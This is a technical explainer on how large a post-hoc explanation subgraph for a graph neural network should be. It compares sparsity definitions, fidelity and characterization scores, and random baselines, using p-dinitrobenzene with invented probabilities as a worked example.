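# How large should an explanation subgraph be? Sparsity and comprehensiveness in explaining graph neural networks

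## What is an explanation subgraph, and what counts as its size?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as its input. A graph is a set of nodes and edges, where each edge joins two nodes. The nodes might be atoms joined by bonds in a molecule, or people joined by friendships in a social network. *Everything is Connected*, a short survey of the field, lists several uses of GNNs, including antibiotic discovery, travel times in Google Maps and product recommendations at Amazon. As with other neural networks, a GNN's output does not include the reasons for it.

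A post-hoc explainer takes a trained GNN and, without changing it, returns the part of the input graph on which one prediction depends. That part is the explanation subgraph, and the rest of the input graph is its complement. There is no agreed rule for how large an explanation subgraph should be, or for how to count its size.

*EiG-Search* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the molecule p-dinitrobenzene, C₆H₄(NO₂)₂, to argue about explanation size. Six carbon atoms form a ring. Four of them carry a hydrogen atom, and the two at opposite ends each carry a nitro group, NO₂, which is one nitrogen with two oxygens. The molecule therefore has 16 atoms. It also has 16 bonds: six in the ring, four from carbon to hydrogen, two from carbon to nitrogen, and four from nitrogen to oxygen. The hypothetical task is to decide whether a molecule contains at least one NO₂ group. If a classifier has learned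 to do this by detecting NO₂ groups, a good explanation of its "yes" should include the nitro groups and leave out the carbon ring.

### How a GNN arrives at a prediction

Every node starts with a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes it. For an atom the list might encode only the chemical element. The GNN then updates these vectors layer by layer, in a procedure called message passing. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, split one layer into three steps. First, for each pair of neighbouring nodes *i* and *j*, the layer computes a message from their current vectors $h_i$ and $h_j$ and the relation $r_{ij}$ between them. Next it aggregates all the messages that arrive at node *i*, for instance by adding them up. Last it combines the total with the node's old vector to get the new one. In symbols, for layer *l*:

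$$m_{ij}^{l} = \mathrm{MSG}(h_i^{l-1}, h_j^{l-1}, r_{ij})$$

$$M_i^{l} = \mathrm{AGG}(\{m_{ij}^{l} : j \in N(i)\})$$

$$h_i^{l} = \mathrm{UPDATE}(M_i^{l}, h_i^{l-1})$$

Here $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of node *i*. Information moves one edge per layer. In p-dinitrobenzene, for example, an oxygen atom's vector reflects the atom itself and its nitrogen after the first layer. After the second, it also reflects the group's other oxygen and the carbon bonded to the nitrogen, because the nitrogen's vector already included information from both after the first layer. The nitrogen on the far side of the ring is six bonds away, so information about it takes at least six layers to reach this oxygen.

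In general, the final vector of a node in an *L*-layer GNN depends only on nodes at most *L* hops away, a fact that *CF-GNNExplainer* (2021) states and builds its explainer on. Ying and colleagues call this neighbourhood the node's computation graph. An explainer for a single node's prediction only has to search within it.

That holds for node classification, where the GNN predicts a label for each node, such as the function of one protein in a network of interacting proteins. In graph classification, the GNN predicts one label for the whole graph, as the NO₂ detector does for a molecule. The GNN sums or averages all the final node vectors into a single vector, then classifies that vector. Every node contributes to it, so the region to explain is the entire graph, however few layers the GNN has.

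Pooling also affects whether an explanation has to be connected. In node classification, as Ying and colleagues point out, a part of the graph with no path to the target node can't influence the prediction, so explanations tend to be connected. After pooling, two separate parts can both matter, as they plausibly do in p-dinitrobenzene.

### From a soft mask to a subgraph

Trying every subgraph quickly becomes impractical, because the number of possible selections doubles with each added bond. The 16 bonds of p-dinitrobenzene already allow 2¹⁶ = 65,536. Explainers therefore take shortcuts, most commonly by scoring individual edges. GNNExplainer gives every edge a weight between 0 and 1, and this set of weights is called a soft mask. The method multiplies each edge by its weight, runs the trained GNN on the weighted graph, and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to preserve the original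 prediction while a penalty pushes the weights down.

A soft mask can give a bond a weight of 40%, although the model was trained on whole bonds. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020) warn in their survey, *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, that fractional weights can introduce new meaning or noise into the input. Turning the mask into a subgraph requires a cutoff. Li, Yang and colleagues (2022) note in a later survey with the same main title, *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, that most explainers need this step because only a few return a subgraph directly.

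Suppose an explainer gives the four nitrogen–oxygen bonds a weight of 0.9, the two carbon–nitrogen bonds 0.6, and the other ten bonds 0.1. The numbers are invented, but they show how much the cut-off decides:

- Keep the top *k* edges, with *k* = 4, and the explanation is the two nitro groups.
- Keep every edge above a threshold of 0.5, and it has six bonds, with the links to the ring included.
- Keep a fixed share, say half, and it has eight bonds. The last two have to come from ten tied ones, so which two is an accident of sorting.

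*PowerGraph* (2024), a benchmark built on power grids, takes the same three options from an earlier evaluation framework, GraphFramEx. It notes that explainers are hard to compare because they return different sizes by default and no size is "good" in itself. A fixed *k* gives every explanation in a dataset the same number of edges, a fixed share gives larger graphs larger explanations, and a fixed threshold gives sizes that depend on how the scores are distributed.

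PyTorch Geometric, a common GNN library, offers three ways to cut off a mask's weights in its explanation module, *torch_geometric.explain*. The "hard" setting turns weights below a threshold into 0 and the others into 1. The "topk" setting keeps the *k* largest weights as they are and zeroes the rest, while "topk_hard" keeps the same *k* elements but sets their weights to 1. These cut-offs are optional, and the module's function for extracting the explanation subgraph drops only elements whose weight is exactly zero. If an uncut mask has small positive weights everywhere, the function therefore returns the whole input graph, with an empty complement.

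### Choosing nodes or choosing edges

An explainer can also score nodes and keep the highest-scoring ones. The resulting subgraph is node-induced, meaning it consists of the chosen nodes plus every edge of the input graph between them. An edge-induced subgraph consists of the chosen edges plus their endpoints. The two procedures can't always produce the same subgraphs, as Lu and colleagues show with three nodes joined in a triangle. If the model relies on a path of two edges, choosing edges can return exactly that path. Choosing nodes can't, because keeping all three nodes also brings in the third edge, and dropping one leaves only a single edge. Of the triangle's seven subgraphs with at least one edge, node selection can produce four, missing the three two-edge paths.

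The same happens in any graph with a cycle, including the carbon ring of p-dinitrobenzene. It doesn't affect the nitro groups. The two oxygens in each group aren't bonded to each other, so choosing the groups' six atoms gives the same subgraph as choosing their four bonds.

Lu and colleagues conclude that explainers should select edges. The triangle shows that they are right about reach for subgraphs that contain edges. Their other argument is weaker. They define the "intuitiveness" of an explanation as the fraction of its separate pieces that contain at least one edge, and prove that edge-induced subgraphs always score 1. But that follows from the definition, since selecting edges can never leave a node on its own. If the presence of a chlorine atom alone decided a molecule's label, the natural explanation would be that single atom, but edge selection would have to include a bond and a neighbouring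 atom too.

Some explainers restrict the shape further. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) introduces SubgraphX, which prunes nodes step by step and considers only connected subgraphs, on the grounds that disconnected nodes are hard to understand. In p-dinitrobenzene, the two nitro groups alone have six atoms and four bonds. The smallest connected subgraph that contains both groups also includes one side of the ring, so it has ten atoms and nine bonds, five of which only connect the groups.

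### What counts as size

The usual measure is sparsity, which Lu and colleagues write as

$$\text{Sparsity} = 1 - \frac{|S|}{|G|}$$

where $|S|$ is the size of the explanation subgraph and $|G|$ the size of the input graph. Higher sparsity means a smaller explanation. The fraction $|S|/|G|$ is the explanation density, so the two always add up to one. Explanation density has nothing to do with how tightly a graph is connected. Graph theory has its own edge density for that, which *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) gives as $2m/(n(n-1))$ for *n* nodes and *m* edges: the share of all possible edges that exist. For p-dinitrobenzene the edge density is 0.13, whatever an explainer does with the molecule.

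Lu and colleagues define "size" as the number of nodes *or* edges. The table applies the formula to one fixed explanation, the two nitro groups of p-dinitrobenzene. Its last two rows leave out the hydrogen atoms, as Lu and colleagues do in their drawing of the molecule.

| What one counts | Kept | Total | Explanation density | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds | 4 | 16 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Atoms | 6 | 16 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
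| Bonds, no hydrogens | 4 | 12 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Atoms, no hydrogens | 6 | 12 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

So a sparsity of 0.75 and a sparsity of 0.5 can describe the same six atoms. In the field's founding paper, Ying and colleagues cap the size of an explanation at $K_M$, which they describe as a number of nodes in one sentence and a number of edges in the next. With $K_M = 4$, the two nitro groups fit under the cap if it counts edges, but not if it counts nodes.

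Software libraries tend to store an undirected edge as two directed ones. In PyTorch Geometric's *Introduction by Example*, a graph with two edges has four entries in its edge list, and the 16 bonds of p-dinitrobenzene would take 32. This doubling doesn't change a ratio as long as both directions of a bond are kept or removed together, but "the top four edges" may now mean two bonds.

For node classification, sparsity also depends on whether the explanation's size is divided by that of the whole graph or only that of the node's neighbourhood. Suppose a two-layer GNN labels single atoms, and its explanation for one oxygen consists of the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds of its group. The whole molecule has 16 bonds, which gives a sparsity of 0.875. Only three bonds lie within two hops of the oxygen, and dividing by those gives 0.33. Dividing by the whole graph is close to useless when the graph is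 large. Ying and colleagues' test graph BA-Shapes has 700 nodes, including 80 five-node patterns shaped like houses and attached to a random base. A one-house explanation has a sparsity of 0.993 over the nodes of the whole graph. Adding five irrelevant nodes doubles the explanation's size but lowers its sparsity only to 0.986.

*GNNX-BENCH* (2023), a comparison of explainers, divides by the number of edges in the target node's *L*-hop neighbourhood. This is the better denominator because edges outside the neighbourhood couldn't be part of the explanation. But scores still aren't comparable between nodes. Li and colleagues point out that removing half the edges may not affect the prediction for a node with many neighbours but may change it sharply for a node with few.

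Size can also be reported as an absolute count instead of a fraction of the graph. *Measuring What Matters* (Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues, 2026) deletes edges in order of their score until the model's prediction changes, and reports the number of deletions. It stops at 100 because it considers all larger sizes equally excessive for a human reader. A count is useful for judging how much a person has to read, but it doesn't show whether four bonds are a quarter of the molecule or nearly all of it.

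*Zorro* (2021) defines sparsity differently, as the entropy of the mask after its weights are scaled to sum to one, which requires no cut-off. With natural logarithms, a mask spread evenly over four bonds has an entropy of 1.39, and one spread evenly over all 16 has 2.77. A lower number therefore means a sparser explanation, the reverse of the ratio. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark that adopts the entropy version, can therefore report "high sparsity" for a mask whose weight is spread almost evenly.

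### The trade-off

Whichever unit is used, a larger explanation subgraph usually holds more of what the model relies on, so deleting it lowers the prediction further (a higher Fidelity+, or comprehensiveness) and keeping it alone lowers the prediction less (a lower Fidelity−, or sufficiency). *FlowX* (2022), which proposes another explainer, describes the same tendency: as sparsity rises and the subgraph shrinks, Fidelity+ tends to fall and Fidelity− to rise. The best-scoring explanation could even be the complete input, which, as *BAGEL* observes, may already do well on every measure of faithfulness to the model. But the complete input would not show a chemist which of 16 bonds mattered. A smaller subgraph is easier to understand but more likely to leave something out. Because an explainer can improve its fidelity scores just by returning more of the graph, Yuan and colleagues recommend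 in their survey that researchers compare explainers only at equal sparsity, which works if all the explainers measure size in the same unit.

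## How is the trade-off measured?

Researchers usually score an explanation subgraph by running the trained GNN two more times, once on the subgraph alone and once on the rest of the graph. If the GNN relied on the subgraph, its prediction should stay about the same in the first run and weaken in the second.

### Fidelity+ and Fidelity−

Let $f(G)$ be the probability that the GNN gives to its predicted class when its input is the whole graph $G$. If $S$ is the explanation subgraph and $G \setminus S$ its complement, then

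$$\text{Fidelity}^+ = f(G) - f(G \setminus S)$$

$$\text{Fidelity}^- = f(G) - f(S)$$

All the terms refer to the class that the GNN predicts for the whole graph, even if it predicts a different class for one of the pieces. Researchers average each score over the graphs in a dataset.

Suppose the explanation for p-dinitrobenzene is its four nitrogen–oxygen bonds, and the GNN gives "contains NO₂" a probability of 0.95 for the whole molecule, 0.94 for the four bonds alone and 0.20 for the molecule without them. (All probabilities for this molecule, here and below, are invented.) Fidelity− is then 0.01 and Fidelity+ is 0.75, so the four bonds do well on both.

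Either score can be negative. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, SubgraphX had an average Fidelity− of −0.11 on graphs made from tweets, so the GNN was on average more confident in its prediction when given the explanation alone than when given the whole tweet. "Lower is better" is hard to apply below zero, because a negative score also reflects a change in the prediction, though towards greater confidence. *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (Verma, Deshmukh and Dasgupta, 2026) avoids negative values by using the absolute change, but this treats a rise in confidence the same as an equal fall.

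The names "comprehensiveness" and "sufficiency" for these two subtractions come from work on text. In *ERASER*, a benchmark for text classifiers, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) measure comprehensiveness by deleting the words that a method has marked as the reasons for a prediction and recording how far the probability falls. They measure sufficiency by keeping only the marked words. They credit both notions to a 2019 paper by Yu and colleagues. *BAGEL* applied both formulas to GNNs, with nodes and edges in place of words. The name "sufficiency" is slightly awkward, since a perfectly sufficient explanation scores zero.

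An explanation's score can also depend on how part of the graph is "removed". One can delete the edges, or keep the graph's structure and overwrite the features. Teufel, Torresi and colleagues (2022), in *MEGAN*, describe setting the removed elements' features to zero as the usual practice, but object that zero may be an ordinary feature value with an effect of its own. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) instead shuffles node features within the graph and averages the predictions over ten shuffles. Any of these procedures may produce an out-of-distribution input, on which the GNN's output is unreliable.

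### Counting labels instead of probabilities

The accuracy form of the two scores ignores how confident the GNN is and records only which class it predicts. In Yuan and colleagues' version,

$$\text{Fidelity}^{+}_{acc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i = y_i) - \mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i^{\,G \setminus S} = y_i)\right]$$

$$\text{Fidelity}^{-}_{acc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i = y_i) - \mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i^{\,S} = y_i)\right]$$

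Here $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and $\hat{y}_i$ is the GNN's prediction for the whole graph *i*. The superscripts mark the GNN's predictions for the complement and for the explanation.

It's less clear what $y_i$ is. Yuan and colleagues call it the original prediction, but then the first term is always 1 and there is no reason to write it out. They also describe the result as a change in accuracy, which suggests the true label. Amara, Ying and colleagues, in *GraphFramEx*, separate the two readings. To explain the "phenomenon" in the data, they compare predictions with the true label and take absolute differences. To explain the model, they compare with the model's own prediction, and the formulas become shorter:

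$$\text{Fidelity}^{+}_{model} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i^{\,G \setminus S} = \hat{y}_i)$$

$$\text{Fidelity}^{-}_{model} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i^{\,S} = \hat{y}_i)$$

The choice between the true label and the model's own prediction matters when the GNN is wrong. Suppose it predicts that a molecule has an NO₂ group when it has none, and deleting the explanation changes this "yes" to the correct "no". The explanation then contains what caused the mistake. With the true label in Yuan and colleagues' formula, the molecule contributes −1 to Fidelity+, the worst possible value. Under either of Amara and colleagues' definitions, it contributes +1. The model's own prediction is the better choice for finding out what the model relies on.

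*A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) lists two measures that give the same information as Fidelity+ and Fidelity−. The "probability of necessity" is the share of graphs whose prediction changes when the explanation is removed, which is the model version of Fidelity+. The "probability of sufficiency" is the share whose prediction the explanation alone reproduces, which equals one minus the model version of Fidelity−.

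### Combining the two scores

The simplest combination is the fidelity difference, Fidelity+ minus Fidelity−. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls*, use it as their main measure. Writing it out shows that the prediction for the whole graph cancels:

$$[f(G) - f(G \setminus S)] - [f(G) - f(S)] = f(S) - f(G \setminus S)$$

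The fidelity difference only compares the explanation with its complement. A negative value means the complement supports the prediction better than the explanation does.

Amara and colleagues recommend the characterization score, a weighted harmonic mean of Fidelity+ and 1 − Fidelity−:

$$\text{charact} = \frac{w_+ + w_-}{\dfrac{w_+}{\text{Fidelity}^+} + \dfrac{w_-}{1 - \text{Fidelity}^-}}$$

Both weights are 0.5 by default. Amara and colleagues compare the score to F1, which combines precision and recall in the same way. The table shows the probability versions for three explanations of p-dinitrobenzene. The smallest has the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds of one nitro group, the next has all four such bonds, and the largest adds four more bonds.

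| Bonds kept | Sparsity | *f* (explanation) | *f* (complement) | Fidelity− | Fidelity+ | Fidelity difference | Characterization score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.875 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.79 |

Two bonds are nearly enough to reproduce the prediction, but deleting them barely changes it because the other nitro group is still there. Four bonds do well on both measures. With eight bonds, Fidelity− improves by 0.01 but Fidelity+ gets worse. This is possible because Fidelity+ does not, by definition, have to rise with size.

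Both combined scores rank the four bonds first, but imbalance affects them differently. The fidelity difference is a rescaled arithmetic mean of Fidelity+ and 1 − Fidelity−, so a strong value on one side can make up for a weak one on the other. The characterization score is a harmonic mean, which is low whenever either part is low. An explanation with a Fidelity+ of 0.485 and a Fidelity− of 0.515 would have the same fidelity difference as the two-bond explanation, −0.03, but a characterization score of 0.485 instead of 0.04.

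Returning the complete input still has an advantage under both combined scores. If the GNN gives "contains NO₂" a probability of 0.10 for an empty graph, then using the whole molecule as the explanation gives a Fidelity− of 0 and a Fidelity+ of 0.85. The resulting characterization score is 0.92, higher than that of any row in the table.

The score also depends on whether fidelities are averaged before or after they are combined. Amara and colleagues' formula combines fidelities already averaged over a dataset. If an explainer returns necessary but insufficient subgraphs for half of the graphs, and sufficient but unnecessary ones for the other half, both averages are 0.5. The characterization score is then also 0.5, although no single explanation is both necessary and sufficient. An explainer that succeeds completely on half of the graphs and fails completely on the rest gets the same score.

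The harmonic mean also doesn't work when a part is zero or negative. Probability-based fidelities can be negative, unlike label-based ones measured against the model's own prediction. Verma and colleagues take absolute values and add 0.01 to each part before dividing. This prevents division by zero but raises low scores slightly, so the two-bond explanation would get 0.06 instead of 0.04.

### Why label-based scores saturate

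Scoring the same three explanations by predicted label removes most of the differences between them. The GNN still predicts "yes" from each explanation alone, so Fidelity− is 0 for all three. Deleting two bonds leaves the prediction unchanged, while deleting four or eight flips it, so Fidelity+ is 0, 1 and 1. The four-bond and eight-bond explanations therefore tie at the maximum characterization score of 1, which can't reflect further improvements.

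Su, Duta and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Hypergraph Neural Networks*, call label-based fidelity "easily saturated" for this reason. They work with hypergraphs, in which one edge can join any number of nodes, but their argument applies equally to ordinary graphs. Their remedy is to compare the GNN's full list of class probabilities before and after. One option is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, where $p$ is the list for the explanation and $q$ the list for the whole graph:

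$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{c} p(c)\log\frac{p(c)}{q(c)}$$

It is zero if the two lists agree and grows as they differ more. For the three explanations of p-dinitrobenzene, it is 0.021, 0.001 and 0. Another option is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. With only two classes, this is the absolute change in the predicted class's probability, so it adds nothing to the probability form of Fidelity−. With more classes, it also measures shifts among the classes the GNN did not predict.

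The finer measures can distinguish explainers that get the same label-based score. On one of Su and colleagues' real datasets, a hypergraph of co-authors, three explainers all have a label-based Fidelity− of 0.01, but their KL divergences are 0.03, 0.05 and 0.07. Label-based measures are too coarse for comparing explanation sizes, but they are the right choice if only the final decision matters, such as whether a transaction gets blocked.

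### The size of a soft mask

*Zorro*'s entropy measure gives the size of a soft mask without a cut-off. If $p_e$ is edge *e*'s share of the mask's total weight, the formula is

$$H(p) = -\sum_{e} p_e \log p_e$$

If *k* edges have equal weight and all the others have none, each of the *k* shares is $1/k$, and

$$H(p) = -k \cdot \frac{1}{k}\log\frac{1}{k} = \log k$$

The entropy $H$ of a mask is largest when the mask weights all edges equally, and it then equals the logarithm of the total number of edges. The quantity $e^{H}$ can be read as an effective number of edges.

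The soft mask described earlier has a weight of 0.9 on four bonds, 0.6 on two and 0.1 on the other ten. Its entropy is 2.33, or about 10 effective bonds, although a cut-off at 0.5 would keep only six. The ten faint bonds hold just 17% of the weight but add a lot to the entropy. Entropy also ignores the overall level of the weights, because they are first divided by their sum, so a mask with 0.9 on every bond has the same entropy as one with 0.01 on every bond.

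*Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) instead uses the average edge weight, which is 0.36 for this mask and would halve if every weight were halved. Neither number measures how well the mask will perform after thresholding. *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022) reports characterization scores both for soft masks and for the subgraphs left after thresholding. In some cases, thresholding made Fidelity+ extremely low, which lowered the characterization score. Fidelity and size should therefore both describe the explanation the reader gets.

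### Reversed signs and loose names

Anyone comparing scores across papers has to check whether higher or lower is better. Verma and colleagues define their "fid−" as $1 - |f(G) - f(S)|$, so higher is better, and the four-bond explanation would score 0.99 instead of 0.01. *GRAFT* (2026), which selects node features rather than edges, uses "Fid−" for the share of the GNN's accuracy that remains when it is given only the selected features. It reports values of 0.20 to 0.35 for two networks of Wikipedia pages, which means that most of the accuracy is lost, though the same values would be tolerable under the usual definition. Amara and colleagues define Fidelity− in the usual way but report 1 − Fidelity− in their experiments. Su and colleagues define one of their measures, a cross-entropy, so that it can never be positive, yet all their reported values are positive, with lower marked as better.

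"Sparsity" has the same problem. Teufel and colleagues mark lower sparsity as better, and *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises* calls the average edge weight "Soft Sparsity", although it rises as the explanation grows. In that paper, one GNN has a Fidelity− of 0.37% on a dataset of molecules, at a "sparsity" of 88.66%. The explanation keeps most of the edge weight, so its low Fidelity− is unremarkable. Under the usual definition of sparsity, the same figures would mean that a tiny subgraph reproduces nearly every prediction.

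The word "comprehensive" also has looser uses. DeYoung and colleagues use it both for their deletion score and for human annotations that mark all the evidence for an answer. *SMUG-Explain* (2024), which explains GNNs trained on musical scores, associates a characterization score close to 1 with "clear, comprehensive, and informative insights" into the model's decisions. (It also describes that score as the harmonic mean of the two fidelities, which, taken literally, would give the excellent four-bond explanation a score of 0.02.) Elsewhere a "comprehensive" explanation can mean one that covers all of a model's decision logic. A high Fidelity+ shows that removing the subgraph weakens the prediction, but it doesn't establish that the subgraph covers all of that logic, because when a prediction depends on two parts of a graph, removing one may weaken it as much as removing both.

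### Fidelity–sparsity curves

Fidelity depends on subgraph size, so measuring it at one size shows only one point on the trade-off. The standard approach is to cut each explainer's ranking at several sizes, measure fidelity at each, and plot it against sparsity. Yuan and colleagues drew such curves for six datasets. A good explainer's Fidelity+ stays high, and its Fidelity− stays low, as sparsity rises and the subgraph shrinks. The order of the explainers can change with sparsity, and so can the gap between them. *FSX* (2026), for example, finds that its own explainer's advantage in Fidelity+ on synthetic data is more pronounced above a sparsity of 0.8, so a comparison at 0.5 alone would have understated it.

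Su and colleagues' experiments show how misleading a comparison without curves can be. They gave several simple explainers the same budget of ten links between nodes and edges, then removed any links not connected to the node whose label was being explained. On a synthetic dataset with planted house-shaped motifs, the label-based Fidelity− was 0.36 for an explainer based on gradients, 0.61 for one based on attention weights and 0.81 for random selection. The remaining explanations also differed in size, with an average of 8.3, 3.6 and 1.2 links respectively. When Su and colleagues compared explanations of equal final size, these baselines all performed similarly, so most of the apparent difference in quality was due to size.

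Researchers often average a curve into one number to keep tables compact. DeYoung and colleagues average over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words in a text, and *BAGEL* uses the same five shares for graphs. These shares suit long documents, but in a molecule with 16 bonds they come to 0.16, 0.8, 1.6, 3.2 and 8 bonds. Rounding down gives 0, 0, 1, 3 and 8, so two of the five explanations are empty and none has four bonds, the number that matter in this molecule.

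Averaging also hides how the score changes with subgraph size. The three Fidelity+ values for p-dinitrobenzene (0.02, 0.75 and 0.65) average 0.47. An explainer that scored 0.47 at every size would have the same average, even though choosing between two and four bonds makes a large difference to the first explainer's score and would make none to the second's.

Chen and colleagues report averages of this kind for their explainer, SeeExplainer, taking the fidelity difference over sparsities of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. On MUTAG, a set of 188 molecules, SeeExplainer averages 0.64 with one of the two GNN types they test, against 0.13 for EiG-Search. But SeeExplainer determines the size of its subgraph itself, and it returns the same subgraph at every nominal sparsity. Chen and colleagues present this as stability, since its score at each level differs from its average by about 10⁻¹⁰, while EiG-Search's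 differs by about 0.15, which is more than its average. The table therefore compares SeeExplainer's score at a single size with EiG-Search's mean score over five imposed sizes, some of them perhaps far too small. The gap may well reflect better explanations, but Chen and colleagues don't state how large SeeExplainer's subgraphs are, so one can't tell how much of it does.

### Random subgraphs of the same size

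Even at equal sparsity, fidelity scores need a baseline, because a random selection of edges scores better as it gets larger. Suppose an idealised NO₂ detector outputs "yes" exactly when at least one nitro group still has both of its nitrogen–oxygen bonds. Four bonds picked at random from p-dinitrobenzene include both nitrogen–oxygen bonds of a nitro group 10% of the time, and deleting the four bonds breaks both groups 17% of the time. With eight random bonds, these figures rise to 43% and 57%, and the label-based characterization score rises from 0.13 to 0.49.

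Teufel and colleagues therefore report a relative fidelity, which is the explanation's Fidelity+ minus that of random explanations with the same sparsity. This separates the effect of which edges are chosen from the effect of how many are chosen. It also removes the reward for returning the whole graph, since a random selection of all the edges is the same graph and the difference is zero.

The correction can change how an explainer is judged. At a sparsity of 0.7, Yuan and colleagues measured a Fidelity+ of 0.497 for GNNExplainer on BA-2Motifs, a synthetic dataset in which one of two planted motifs decides each graph's label. Random selection scored 0.490, and SubgraphX scored 0.864. On BBBP, a dataset of molecules, GNNExplainer scored 0.106, below the random 0.121. It did clearly better than chance on BA-Shapes, with 0.293 against 0.188. GNNExplainer's raw score was higher on BA-2Motifs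 than on BA-Shapes, but only the BA-Shapes score is evidence that it chose edges well.

Subtracting a random baseline doesn't make explanations of different sizes comparable. In Teufel and colleagues' test on synthetic graphs, where the model predicts a number instead of a class, GNNExplainer has a relative fidelity of 0.78 and a simple gradient method 0.57. But GNNExplainer's explanations are also larger (0.22 against 0.12 on the study's scale), and a good explainer can include more of the edges that matter in a larger explanation. Subtracting the baseline at every point of the curve is better. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) does this for characterization scores, at the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the edges within two hops of each node.

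The random subgraphs also have to go through the same processing as the explainer's. Su and colleagues' random explanations shrank from ten links to 1.2 because scattered links rarely connect to the target node. If an explainer returns only connected subgraphs, a fair baseline would draw random connected subgraphs of the same final size. Because a single random draw can score well by chance, the baseline should average several draws. DeYoung and colleagues use ten in *ERASER*.

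## Why does a larger subgraph usually capture more, and when does it capture less?

Larger explanations usually score better, as *DAG Matters! GFlowNets Enhanced Explainer For Graph Neural Networks* (2023) notes. Part of this follows mathematically, but adding an edge to an explanation isn't guaranteed to bring the GNN's output closer to the original prediction, and in several experiments it didn't.

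### What mathematics guarantees

One guarantee concerns information. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another, and Ying and colleagues designed GNNExplainer to look for the subgraph that has the most of it in common with the GNN's prediction. *Core Knowledge Learning Framework for Graph Adaptation and Scalability Learning* (2024) writes this objective as

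$$\max_{S}\; MI(Y, S) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = S)$$

where $Y$ is the GNN's prediction for the whole graph, $S$ is the explanation subgraph and $H$ is the entropy, which here measures uncertainty about the prediction. The trained GNN doesn't change, so $H(Y)$ doesn't either, and the explainer only has to make the second term small.

Now let $T$ be a subgraph that contains all of $S$ and some further edges. The chain rule for mutual information gives

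$$MI(Y, T) = MI(Y, S) + MI(Y, T \setminus S \mid S)$$

The last term is the information that the extra edges add about the prediction once $S$ is known. It can't be negative, so adding edges to $S$ never reduces the information about the prediction. Someone who knows $T$ can always ignore the extra edges and reason from $S$ alone.

A larger subgraph captures more on average over many graphs, but not for every graph. For example, p-nitroaniline is a carbon ring with a nitro group at one end and an amino group, NH₂, at the other. Suppose someone has to guess whether this molecule contains a nitro group, and at first sees only the nitrogen of the amino group. The nitrogen makes a nitro group seem more likely. Seeing that this nitrogen carries two hydrogens then makes a nitro group seem less likely, even though the molecule has one. Seeing the hydrogens makes the guess worse for this molecule,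 but over many molecules it helps more often than it misleads.

A second guarantee comes from the way a budget works. Verma and colleagues define their search as one over all subgraphs with at most *B* edges. If $q(S)$ is any score for which higher is better, the best result within the budget is

$$F(B) = \max_{|E(S)| \le B} q(S)$$

where $|E(S)|$ is the number of edges in $S$. Every subgraph that fits a budget of six edges also fits a budget of eight, so $F(8)$ can't be lower than $F(6)$. In the earlier example of p-dinitrobenzene, explanations with two, four and eight bonds had fidelity differences of −0.03, 0.74 and 0.65. If these were the only candidates, the best results for budgets of two, four and eight bonds would be −0.03, 0.74 and 0.74, because a search with a budget of eight could still return the four-bond explanation.

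The guarantee holds only if the search finds the best subgraph, can return fewer edges than the budget allows, and maximises the same score that researchers report. Most explainers fail at least one of these conditions.

The last guarantee is that the whole graph always has a Fidelity− of zero. But Fidelity− can also be negative, and *View-based Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) treats negative values as desirable. If one starts from a subgraph with a Fidelity− of −0.11, SubgraphX's average on the tweet graphs, and adds edges until the whole graph is restored, Fidelity− must rise to 0, so at least one addition makes it worse. The same is true of any subgraph with a negative Fidelity−, so a larger explanation isn't always better.

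### Why the scores can still get worse

Many explainers rank the edges once, keep exactly *k* of them and run the GNN on the result. None of the guarantees constrains how the GNN's output changes as *k* increases. The GNN can't ignore the extra edges, as a person who knows $T$ could, because every edge carries messages that change the vectors of the nodes it joins.

The entropy in the first formula doesn't help here either, because with two classes, a GNN that gives the original class a probability of 0.05 has the same output entropy as one that gives it 0.95. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) warns that cutting a subgraph down after the explainer has finished can flip the predicted label, and recommends checking the final subgraph for this. The same check makes sense after adding edges.

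Recall, the share of a known correct explanation that the subgraph contains, never falls when each subgraph in a sequence contains the previous one, because adding edges can't remove any that are already there. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* finds that recall can differ substantially between cut-offs and describes this as a trade-off between compactness and completeness. But recall requires a known correct explanation, and it doesn't measure how the GNN responds to everything else in the subgraph.

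Lu and colleagues give an example in which adding edges to the explanation makes Fidelity+ worse. A GNN sorts molecules into class *a*, marked by an NO₂ group, and class *b*, marked by a carbon ring. It puts p-dinitrobenzene, which has both, in class *a*. Deleting the two nitro groups makes the probability of *a* fall sharply. Deleting some ring bonds as well weakens the evidence for *b*, so the probability of *a* goes back up.

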